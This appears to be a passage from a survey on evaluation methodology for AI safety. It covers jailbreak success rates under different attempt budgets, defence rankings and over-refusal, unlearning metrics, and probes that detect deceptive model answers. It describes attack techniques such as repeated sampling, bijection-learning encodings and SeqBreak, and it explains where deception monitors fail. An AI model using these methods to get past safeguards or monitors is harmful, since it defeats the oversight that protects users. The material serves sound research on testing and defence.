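If more attempts raise the ASR of any attack, part of a jailbreak's score may come from repetition alone. Nguyen and colleagues tested this by sending 50 unmodified requests 100 times each to Llama 2, at a commonly used default temperature. With one attempt per request, the success rate had been zero under all three judges. After 100 attempts, at least one response counted as a success for 100% of the requests under phrase matching, 80% under the fine-tuned classifier and 50% under the StrongREJECT criteria.

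The 50% is higher than the score of any of the eight jailbreaks tested on Llama 2 under the same judge. The best of them, DeepInception, scored 30% from a single response. A jailbreak given many attempts therefore needs a baseline given equally many, though this result doesn't make repetition the better attack. Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing the unmodified requests both once and with as many attempts as the attack gets.

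Chouldechova and colleagues found a similarly strong baseline on another set of requests. When they sampled 50 responses per request at a very high temperature, unmodified requests reached a success rate of 83% on Llama 2-7B. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on that model with about as many attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and some of the requests were not really harmful, so the comparison is approximate.

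The strength of this baseline depends on the model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* allowed 80 attempts per request, both for four attacks that use a language model to write prompts and for the unmodified requests. On Vicuna, the unmodified requests scored 98%, higher than all four attacks (70% to 91%). On GPT-4o, they scored only 11%, while the attacks scored between 34% and 87%.

Repeating a request can also change which model looks safer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to five models 10,000 times each without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples. By the end, Llama had given harmful responses to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%.

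Results at such large budgets are hard to interpret because judge errors accumulate over attempts, just as successes do. If a judge wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, independently each time, the attack would appear to succeed on about 63% of requests after 10,000 samples, even if the model never produced a harmful answer. A judge that is accurate enough for a one-attempt ASR may therefore be useless for ASR@10,000, and the change of order between Llama and Qwen could come partly from judge errors.

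### One attack with many settings

Attackers can also vary an attack's settings. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, argue that researchers should report how an attack performs across all the settings they tested, and propose two measures for this. The variant sensitivity measure (VSM) shows how far the best setting is from the average:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

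It is 0 if all variants do equally well and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one tested variant breaks, so it is an ensemble ASR over settings.

The tests on Mistral-7B included PAIR, with three prompt templates and up to three rounds of revision. They also included bijection learning, which teaches the model a letter-substitution code through examples and then sends the request in that code.

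| | PAIR | Bijection learning |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tested | 9 | 36 |
| Best ASR | 69% | 81% |
| Mean ASR | 39.7% | 15.9% |
| VSM | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| UC | 88% | 100% |

Bijection learning leads on best ASR and UC, while PAIR leads on mean ASR. On Qwen3-0.6B, the other model tested with both attacks, PAIR leads on all three metrics. Across both attacks and all the models, UC was at least 18 points higher than the best ASR, because different variants broke different requests. Fixing only the weaknesses that the best variant exposed would leave the others unfixed.

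However, the mean and VSM depend heavily on which variants the researchers include. Bijection learning has a setting for how many letters the code leaves unchanged. The six most successful variants on Mistral-7B leave all 26 unchanged, so by the paper's definition they send the request without encoding it. Those six have a mean ASR of about 66%, while the other 30 average 6% and the best of them reaches 28%. PAIR leads on both best and mean ASR if we count only the variants that encode the request, but bijection learning leads on both if we count only the six that don't.

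UC has a similar weakness because adding variants can raise it but never lower it. Bijection learning had four times as many variants as PAIR, so comparing their UC scores again means comparing attacks with unequal budgets. Maple and colleagues ask researchers to list the variants behind each figure, which at least lets readers check whether budgets were equal. They also accept that best ASR is meaningful, since it shows what an attacker who had found the strongest setting could do.

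### Whether defences change places

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* tested 19 attacks and 15 defences on 100 harmful requests with controlled budgets. Its main score is an ASR@N that pools an attack's variants as well as its repeats, so an attack with more variants gets fewer repeats of each. The appendix gives the average ASR of a single run, in which each variant gets one turn. The next table compares the two scores for four attacks, averaged over six models without added defences.

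| Attack | Attempts per run | ASR for one run | Full budget | ASR for full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSN | 5 | 47.3% | 15 | 54.8% |
| Adaptive | 1 | 46.2% | 15 | 59.2% |
| GPTFuzzer | 80 | 49.2% | 80 | 49.2% |
| ReNeLLM | 20 | 48.3% | 80 | 76.2% |

DSN narrowly beats Adaptive on one run but loses on the full budget, and GPTFuzzer and ReNeLLM also swap places. In both pairs, the attack that leads on one run had more attempts in that run, so the full-budget ranking better shows which attack achieves more with the same number of attempts.

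The ranking of defences was much more stable. The study rates each defence by how much it reduces the full-budget ASR, averaged over five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. It tested three types of individual defence: input guards, which block harmful prompts; input modifications, which add safety instructions or examples to the prompt; and output guards, which check the model's response. Within each type, the order of the four individual defences stays the same when the reductions are recalculated from the one-run scores.

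Some defences change rank on particular attacks when the attempt budget changes, but the gaps are small. Against SeqBreak, which hides a harmful request in a series of harmless ones, the input guard GPT-OSS-safeguard does slightly better than WildGuard when the attack gets one run and slightly worse when it gets its full budget. On Vicuna, the full-budget attack succeeds on 26% of requests against GPT-OSS-safeguard and 23% against WildGuard. With 100 requests, chance could easily produce a gap of 3 points.

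A larger budget can still make a defence look much weaker without changing its rank. With the output guard Llama Guard in place, SeqBreak succeeded on 35% of requests to Vicuna in an average run but 97% over the full budget of 36 attempts. The study also chose its attacks by testing them on undefended models, so it may have missed the defence-specific attacks that a persistent attacker would look for.

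### Counting refusals of harmless requests

A defence that blocked every prompt would score perfectly on any version of ASR. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* therefore also measures the quality of answers to ordinary instructions and the share of 250 harmless prompts that each defence refuses. These prompts, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card, resemble harmful ones. The table gives the results for three combinations of defences on GPT-5.4-mini.

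| Combination | Reduction in ASR | Change in answer quality | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two input guards, a safety reminder and three output guards | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| Two input guards and two output guards | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| Two lightweight input guards | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |

The lightweight combination ranks worst on security and answer quality but best at avoiding refusals of harmless prompts. The pattern is the same on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Its guards can only block a prompt or let it through, so answer quality presumably falls because they block ordinary instructions. If so, the two tests give different results on over-refusal because they use different harmless prompts, and the better choice depends on which kind users send more often.

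The averages of 92.3% and 90.4% also make the last two combinations look more alike than they are. Each is the mean of the percentage reductions for five attacks, so an attack that had broken only 4 of the 200 requests before any defence counts as much as the others. Out of 1,000 pairs of attack and request, 3 still succeeded against the combination with output guards and 44 against the lightweight one.

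### Which budget fits which threat

A single attempt reasonably models a casual user who gives up after one refusal. The average ASR estimates that user's chance of getting a harmful answer, if the test requests resemble what such users ask. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once gave the wrong safe or unsafe label for 7.6% of prompts, and it recommends at least three samples per prompt. Three samples may be enough to learn how a model usually responds, but a response that occurs 1% of the time would appear in only about 3% of such tests.

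For a persistent attacker, ASR@N is the better measure, with N set to the number of attempts the attacker can make before running out of money or losing access. If the attacker can also switch methods, the score should pool variants too. Both scores assume that the attacker can recognise a successful answer. Someone without the expertise to pick out one correct set of instructions from 100 responses would benefit more from an attack that works consistently, which is an argument for the all-attempts score in some cases.

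Even very rare failures matter when a model has many users. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful response. The model would produce one harmful response a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a small test can miss such failures entirely. They developed a way to predict them for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested.

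The expected number of harmful responses is the number of queries multiplied by the average probability that the attack succeeds, so it ranks attacks by average ASR regardless of how many people use the model. If users tried the two invented attacks equally often on the same mix of requests, attack A would produce two and a half times as many harmful responses as attack B. For a developer trying to reduce the total amount of abusive text, A is the more urgent problem. But if a single answer could help someone cause a catastrophe, B may be worse, because with enough attempts it will succeed on every request, including the half that A can never break.

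## Unlearning: forgotten by which test

A jailbreak can only extract knowledge a model already contains, so some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge through machine unlearning. Unlearning alters the trained model instead of retraining it from scratch. Companies may also need it when someone asks them to erase personal data or a publisher objects to the use of a book.

Researchers call the data to remove the forget set and the rest the retain set. Ideally, unlearning produces a model that behaves like the retrained model, which is trained from the start on the retain set alone. In *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, Kim, Cha and Kim (2025) spent more than three days retraining an image classifier, while the fastest unlearning methods they tried took about half an hour. Retraining a modern language model takes too much computation to attempt, according to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*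 (2026), so researchers have to judge forgetting by indirect signs.

They mostly use six kinds of metric:

- Forget accuracy is the share of the forget set that the model still gets right. For written answers, overlap metrics such as ROUGE count the words an answer shares with the correct one.
- The truth ratio compares the probabilities p that the model gives to a correct answer and to a similar wrong one: p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong)).
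- Extraction strength measures how little of a text the model needs to see before it completes the rest word for word. If it needs the first four words of a ten-word answer, the score is 0.6.
- Membership inference is an attack that guesses, usually from the model's confidence, whether an example was in the training data.
- Internal similarity compares the model's activations with those of the retrained model on the same inputs.
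- Retained ability, or utility, is performance on the retain set and on general tests.

Whether a lower forget accuracy is better depends on what is in the forget set. If the forget set is a random tenth of a classifier's cat photographs, a model retrained without them would still recognise most of them, because it was trained on other cat photographs. An unlearned model that gets them all wrong has therefore lost too much. For this reason, *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) scores the gap between the unlearned model's forget accuracy and the retrained model's. If the forget set contains every cat photograph, the retrained model scores zero, so the lowest accuracy is the best.

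### Eight methods and twenty invented authors

In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) compared eight unlearning methods on TOFU, a task with 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can only know the facts from this training data. The researchers trained a small Llama model on all 200 authors and then used each method to make it forget 20 of them.

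GradDiff increases the model's error on the forget set while reducing it on the retain set. NPO and SimNPO are more stable versions of the same idea. IdkNLL and IdkDPO teach the model to reply "I don't know", and AltPO teaches it to give plausible false answers. RMU scrambles the model's internal activations on the forget set, and UNDIAL lowers its confidence in the correct words.

The memorization score in the table below combines four metrics, including extraction strength and the truth ratio, and reverses them so that a higher score means less remaining knowledge. The privacy score measures how closely the results of four membership inference attacks match those on the retrained model. Each overall score is a harmonic mean, so a single low component lowers it sharply.

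| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
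| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |

GradDiff ranks first on memorization and last on privacy, while SimNPO ranks sixth on memorization and first on privacy. Kendall's tau between the memorization and privacy rankings is −0.54. Leaving privacy out of the overall score moves GradDiff from last place to first, and tau between the overall rankings with and without privacy is −0.46.

The retrained model explains the conflict. Its memorization score is only 0.31, because a model that has never read about an author can still guess common phrases and likely answers. GradDiff goes far past that point. Its model finds the true answers so improbable that an attacker can recognise the forget set by how badly the model does on it. The score without privacy rewards this. By the same formula, the retrained model would get 0.47 and rank below six of the eight methods. (The paper lists 0.58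 for it, which appears to be the figure from the three-part score.)

The ranking also depends on how researchers tune the methods. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by memorization and utility alone, since developers normally don't have the retrained model needed to measure privacy. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, ran the same eight methods on the same task but included privacy when choosing the settings. In their study, AltPO's privacy score was 0.95 instead of 0.06, and AltPO came first overall. RMU dropped from second place to sixth. Tau between the two teams' overall rankings is 0.04, so the rankings are practically unrelated. The teams may have differed in other ways, but AltPO's low privacy score in the first study clearly wasn't a fixed property of the method.

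### Testing the metrics themselves

Dorna and colleagues also tested 12 of the metrics, using more than 450 models. They call a metric faithful if it separates models that have the knowledge from models that don't, and robust if its result holds when someone later alters the model. LATEC used the same two words to describe explanations.

The faithfulness test compares 30 models trained on the forget-set facts, presented as questions, paraphrases or biographies, with 30 models trained without them. Some of the second group were trained on wrong answers or celebrity biographies instead. A metric's score is the chance that it gives a higher value to a model with the knowledge than to one without it.

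For robustness, they took models that the metric had classed as unlearned and that had kept at least 80% of their utility. They stored the weights at lower precision (quantization), or trained the model on the forget set once more (relearning). The scores are

quantization = min(metric before / metric after, 1)

relearning = min(rise in the retrained model / rise in the unlearned model, 1)

An unlearned model probably never lost the knowledge if a metric jumps after quantization, or if the model learns the facts much faster than the retrained model does. The table gives six of the 12 metrics, with the overall scores from a later test by Lee and colleagues in the last column.

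| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Overall | Overall, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership inference (loss) | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

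Exact memorization is the share of words the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. Of the 12 metrics, the truth ratio is the most faithful, but extraction strength is the most robust and the best overall. The four membership inference metrics are the least robust. The privacy score, which ranks SimNPO first and GradDiff last, consists entirely of these four metrics, and this weakens the comparison of methods.

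Lee and colleagues objected that the robustness formulas penalise only rises. Quantization can garble a model's answers and so lower ROUGE, whatever the model knows, and the original formula gives full marks for that. They replaced it with

quantization = 1 − |after − before| / (after + before)

and changed the relearning formula in the same way. The truth ratio dropped from joint third to ninth of the original 12 metrics. Tau between the two rankings of those metrics is 0.32, although part of the change comes from using different models. Extraction strength stayed first among them, which makes it the safest choice if one has to pick a single output metric for TOFU.

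That advice may not carry over to other models. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on a model that takes images as well as text. BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first among 13 metrics, and a version of ROUGE ranked second.

A more basic problem with their comparison of ten unlearning methods is that the combined score for forgetting barely distinguished a model that had forgotten nothing (0.687) from the retrained model (0.696). On the overall score, the model that had forgotten nothing beat three of the ten methods, and the two top-scoring methods beat the retrained model. A ranking by overall score is therefore weak evidence of which method comes closest to retraining.

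### Looking inside the model

A model can stop giving an answer and still hold the information internally. To test for this, Kim and colleagues removed 100 of the 1,000 classes from an ImageNet classifier and compared its internal representations with those of a model retrained without those classes. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 100 when two models arrange the same images in the same way. The membership inference score here is the percentage of forget-set images that an attack classifies as absent from the training data.

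| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Membership inference | CKA with retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | not given | 89.8 |
| DUCK | 0.9 | 74.6 | 99 | 90.7 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 1.0 | 79.5 | 99 | 91.6 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 99 | 68.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 98 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 9.9 | 79.5 | 87 | 87.6 |

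Gradient ascent, which increases the error on the forget set, does well on forget accuracy and membership inference but has a CKA of only 8.3. It badly damages the model, as can also be seen in its retain accuracy. DUCK, which pushes forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class, passes every output test, but its CKA of 90.7 is close to the 89.8 of the original model, which has forgotten nothing. Kim and colleagues found that many methods mainly change the classifier's last layer, and that changing only that layer gives similar output scores.

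The paper emphasises that output tests and internal tests rank the methods differently, but much of the disagreement disappears once the output score includes retained ability. Across the nine methods, tau between forget accuracy and the paper's combined internal score is 0.42. It rises to 0.78 when the output score covers both forget and retain accuracy, and the main change is that fine-tuning moves from sixth place to third.

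CKA is also a questionable metric. A model retrained on the 900 remaining classes learns much the same features as the original, so the scores for forgetting nothing and forgetting perfectly are close together. When Kim and colleagues removed 300 classes instead of 100, and chose ones that closely resembled the test images, the internal scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling fell while their output scores hardly changed. In Lee and colleagues' test on language models, CKA had a faithfulness of only 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5.

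Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, used a different internal test. They replaced the model's last layer with a new one trained on all the classes, kept the other layers frozen, and checked whether the model could recognise the forgotten class again. After a method called Random-label was used to unlearn one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image collection, the model's forget accuracy was zero. With a new last layer, it recognised 92.5% of the forgotten images, against 94.0% for the original model.

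The retrained model, which was never trained on the class, also reached 77.4% on this test. Features learned from cars and ships evidently help with aeroplanes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the retrained model reached 85.2%, higher than the original model and all seven unlearning methods. A high score therefore doesn't prove that a model retains anything from the removed data.

The ranking also depends on whether the best score is the lowest one or the one closest to the retrained model's. On CIFAR-10, SVD is best by the first standard, at 61.8%, and SCRUB by the second, at 74.8%. Gao and colleagues prefer lower scores and propose a change to the last layer that achieves them. With that change, the UNSIR method improved on the internal test, where its score fell from 85.3% to 31.2%, but got worse on ordinary forget accuracy, which rose from 0.5% to 12.9%.

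Lee and colleagues' own metric, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), tests whether the original model can still use the knowledge left in the unlearned model. They copy the unlearned model's activity into the original model, one layer at a time, and measure how far the probability of the right answer drops. A score of 1 means the probability drops as far as it does with activity from the retrained model. UDS had the highest faithfulness of 20 metrics, at 0.97. Adding UDS to the privacy score made NPO and SimNPO swap second and third place. The swap is fragile, because choosing NPO's settings with UDS in mind raised its UDS from 0.62 to about 0.82, above SimNPO's 0.74.

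### When the internal test cannot rank the methods

Internal tests do not always reveal differences that output tests miss. Cosma and Finke (2026), in *RULER*, trained small networks on ten datasets of tabular records and applied gradient ascent, fine-tuning, SCRUB and NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. Their main metric asks whether forgotten records sit as close to their positions in the retrained model as retained records do:

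gap = mean similarity of forgotten records − median similarity of retained records

All four methods passed the membership inference test on average, but the gap on an internal metric was negative for every method and every size of forget set, and statistically significant in 10 of 12 cases. Cosma and Finke interpret this as a trace of the forgotten data. Neither membership inference nor the two internal metrics could distinguish any pair of methods. Retain accuracy did distinguish fine-tuning and SCRUB, which kept about 85%, from the other two methods, which kept about 84%, a small but significant difference.

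The methods may still differ internally by less than the test could detect. The gaps were mostly between 0.001 and 0.002, on a scale where identical representations score 1, and they depended on the metric's settings. Using the mean for retained records instead of the median reduced the number of significant results on a simpler statistical test from 12 of 12 to 3 of 12, and changed the sign of the gap in five cases. Training the networks on small batches of data instead of the whole set made the gap positive for three of the four methods. Results this sensitive are weak evidence for a trace, and even weaker evidence for ranking the methods.

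The second metric did show large differences when the forget set contained every photograph of certain people. It ranks how close each forgotten record is to its nearest retained neighbour, and the expected score is 0.5 if the record blends in. Before unlearning, the score was 0.94 for the smallest forget set. SCRUB lowered it to 0.24, while gradient ascent and fine-tuning left it at 0.70 or above. One should compare these scores with a retrained model's before treating them as evidence that a model remembers the records, because even the retrained model scored some way from 0.5 on some of the tabular datasets.

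### Which test for which purpose

For privacy, the retrained model is a fair independent standard. A person who wants their records erased can reasonably expect a model that behaves as if it had never seen them. A model that retains the records or fails conspicuously on them does not meet that expectation, so GradDiff deserves its low rank on TOFU. Membership inference suits this purpose because it works on single records, but its robustness is poor, so developers should repeat it after quantization. CKA compares whole sets of data, which makes it too coarse to check one person's request.

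A copyright holder is more likely to care whether the model reproduces the text. Extraction strength and exact memorization measure this directly. A trace of the book in the model's internal representations matters less if nobody can recover the text from it. The model retrained without the book is still a useful reference, since it may be able to recite a famous passage that other documents quote. Accuracy on questions about the book could rank the methods wrongly for this purpose, because a model can know the plot without being able to reproduce the prose.

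Retraining is least suitable as a standard when the goal is to remove dangerous knowledge. A model retrained without a set of virology papers might still derive much of the same information from textbooks, and matching that model would not make anyone safer. An unlearned model with less of this knowledge than the retrained one is therefore better, provided its other abilities survive, and it hardly matters if an attacker can tell what the developers removed. The score without privacy, which ranks GradDiff first, suits this purpose better.

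Asking an unlearned model questions is not enough to test whether it has lost the knowledge, because somebody with access to the weights could retrain it briefly and recover what it seemed to forget. The score should therefore include relearning. The questions themselves can also mislead. WMDP, a common benchmark for hazardous knowledge, uses multiple-choice questions, and *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) found that the order of the options can change the result. Moving the correct answers to position D raised GradDiff's unlearning score from 76 to 100, because the unlearned model tended to choose the same letter whatever the question.

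It may still be possible to rank methods without a retrained model. Lee and colleagues recalculated UDS using only the drop in the original model's confidence, and the order of 150 unlearned models barely changed (Spearman's correlation was 0.994). However, the recalculated score lost its scale, so a developer could tell which method had removed more but not whether any had removed enough.

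## Detectors of false or deceptive answers: average performance against performance at a fixed alarm rate

A developer can also leave a model as it is and monitor its answers. Hallucination detectors look for answers that are fluent but false, and deception detectors look for statements that the model believes to be false. Most detectors give each answer a suspicion score and raise an alarm if the score is above some threshold. Researchers can compare detectors at one threshold or average their performance over all thresholds, and the two choices can produce different rankings.

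### One threshold or all of them

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of bad answers that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of good answers that do. Lowering the threshold increases both. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold, from (0, 0), where nothing raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where everything does.

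The area under this curve, the AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing therefore gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

Suppose two invented detectors have ROC curves made of straight lines. Detector A's curve passes through (0.01, 0.60), and detector B's passes through (0.01, 0.10) and (0.20, 0.95). Adding up the areas under the lines gives

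A: 0.01 × 0.60/2 + 0.99 × (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.80

B: 0.01 × 0.10/2 + 0.19 × (0.10 + 0.95)/2 + 0.80 × (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.88

| False positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 10% |
| 5% | 62% | 28% |
| 13% | 65% | 64% |
| 20% | 68% | 95% |

B has the higher AUROC, but A catches more bad answers at any false positive rate below about 13%. B's advantage comes from higher rates, which many users could not tolerate.

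If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers contain 100 deceptive ones. At a 1% false positive rate, detectors A and B each raise 999 false alarms. A catches 60 deceptive answers, so about one in 18 of its alarms is correct, while B catches 10, so about one in 100 of its alarms is correct. B could catch 95 at a 20% false positive rate, but it would also raise 19,980 false alarms. Running B at 20% instead of A at 1% makes sense only if missing a deceptive answer is at least 540 times as bad as a false alarm. If half of all answers were deceptive, that choice would make sense even if a miss were only slightly more than half as bad as a false alarm.

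AUROC does not depend on how rare bad answers are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of detectors for faulty tool use, considers this an advantage when comparing models that make errors at different rates. It is a drawback when choosing a detector to deploy, because the harm from false alarms depends on that rarity. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and blocking too many of them could make a safeguard unusable.

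Recall at a fixed false positive rate can change sharply with a small change in that rate. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a jailbreak detector's recall on one family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as its false positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%, so detectors could rank very differently at 5% than at 8%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a rate. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses it as the main metric because the aim is to learn how well a model's internal activity separates lies from truth, rather than to build a working alarm.

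### Who labels the answers

Both metrics require researchers to know which answers are false. For hallucinations, they usually ask a model questions with known answers and let a program compare its replies with the reference answers. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that the reply and the reference share in the same order. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of the reply (P) and by the length of the reference (R), and combines the two:

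F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the reference answer is "Canberra". The reply "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.29. With the common threshold of 0.3, this correct reply counts as a hallucination. If the reference were that full sentence, the same sentence with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" would score 0.83 and count as correct.

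*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much the labelling method matters, using answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The answers were labelled once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The table shows each detector's average AUROC on Llama's answers, with its rank in brackets.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge's labels |
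|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | How many dimensions the model's internal activity spans | 0.765 (1) | 0.638 (4) |
| Eigenscore | How much internal activity varies between repeated answers | 0.763 (2) | 0.686 (3) |
| Semantic entropy | How much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.751 (3) | 0.760 (1) |
| Perplexity | How improbable the model found its own words | 0.715 (4) | 0.725 (2) |
| LN-entropy | Uncertainty over repeated answers, adjusted for length | 0.547 (5) | 0.617 (5) |
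| LogDet | The spread of internal activity within one answer | 0.545 (6) | 0.520 (6) |

Kendall's tau between the two rankings is 0.33, and every pair of detectors that changes order includes eRank or Eigenscore. With this many questions, chance probably doesn't explain why eRank falls from slightly ahead of semantic entropy to 0.12 behind it.

The paper also reports that showing the model five example answers makes the evaluation more reliable, because the two sets of scores generally move closer together. But the rankings don't always become more similar. For the five detectors tested on Mistral both with and without examples, tau fell from 0.4 to −0.2 when examples were added. With examples, semantic entropy ranked last under ROUGE and first under the judge.

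The paper's most prominent figure, a 45.9% drop for perplexity, overstates the change. Perplexity's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper gets 45.9% by dividing the difference by the lower score instead of the original one. Still, 0.584 is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers to find out which labels to trust. ROUGE and the judge each found 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers ROUGE marked as wrong really were, compared with 74% for the judge. The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample.

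### When the detector and the labels share a bias

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out how labelling errors change AUROC when they are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let p be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and q the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. Their result simplifies to

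expected AUROC = 0.5 + (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64. Every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same as long as p + q is greater than 1. As with judges of jailbreaks, the ranking can change when the errors favour particular methods.

Answer length can cause such errors, because ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct. A detector that tends to flag long answers will match those wrong labels and appear more accurate than it is. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the correlation between score and answer length on Llama was 0.76 for eRank and 0.83 for Eigenscore, but only 0.44 for semantic entropy. These correlations fit the changes in the table, but length cannot be the whole explanation, because perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 and did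 not do worse.

Santilli and colleagues looked for the same problem in a larger comparison of eight detection methods, using four models, four datasets and seven ways of labelling the answers. The ranking changed with the labels, and the relative performance of perplexity, trained probes and a method based on the probability of the whole answer varied most. Counting the words or characters in an answer was competitive when the labels came from text overlap, but ranked last when they came from a model judge.

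Four people rated each of 450 answers, and the model judges agreed best with their ratings. That makes the rankings under those judges more credible, though not equally for every method. Santilli and colleagues trained one probe on labels from the same model that served as a judge, so the probe could learn to predict the judge's mistakes. They acknowledge that this could inflate a method's score, but expect the effect to be small because the judge makes few errors.

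The two studies differ on whether answer length helps detect wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Progress*, wrong answers tended to be longer even when a judge assigned the labels. The average length of ten answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, second only to semantic entropy at 0.732. The studies used different prompts and mostly different models, and length may be informative only when the prompt allows long answers. A detector that uses length is therefore not necessarily exploiting a flaw in the labels, but it should be required to outperform a simple word count.

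Better labels also don't help when the test data contains clues to the answer. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 hallucination detectors on 12 models. A simple measure of text similarity, with no access to the models' internal activity, scored almost perfectly on some popular datasets because of how researchers had built them. When the study controlled for those clues, most established detectors performed close to chance.

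### Detecting lies at a fixed alarm rate

Researchers studying deception have paid more attention to alarm rates. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on a model's activity when it was told to be honest or deceptive. They reported recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual words and word fragments, although the detector classifies a whole response by its average score. Setting the threshold using whole-response scores reduced recall on a role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%. The mistake could not have affected AUROC, which doesn't use a chosen threshold.

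Cooney and colleagues also compared detectors on 13 models they had trained to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. One detector was a version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe, and another read the model's activity while the model answered whether it had just lied. Both had an AUROC of 0.75, but their balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of honest answers not flagged, was 0.52 for the first and 0.65 for the second. Changing the metric therefore showed a large practical difference, although it broke a tie rather than reversing the ranking.

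Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) do report full reversals in *The Geometry of Lies*. They tested detectors on five sets of lies and honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The base probe was trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. The three "contrasts" each compare the model's activity in deceptive roles with its activity in honest ones, using different sets of roles. Each threshold flagged 1% of the model's responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. The last column is calculated from the paper's recall and balanced accuracy.

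| Detector (layer 20) | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate on the test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended contrast | 0.887 | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Knowledge-denial contrast | 0.863 | 30.5% | 18.7% |
| Published contrast | 0.750 | 6.9% | 0.1% |
| Base probe | 0.697 | 48.9% | 4.7% |

The base probe has the lowest AUROC and the highest recall, and tau between the two rankings is −0.33. However, the last column shows that the detectors had different false alarm rates on the test set. A threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary responses flagged almost 5% of the honest test answers for the base probe and only 0.5% for the extended contrast. The recall figures show how many of these lies each detector catches when its threshold is set on ordinary responses. They don't show which detector catches more lies for the same number of false alarms.

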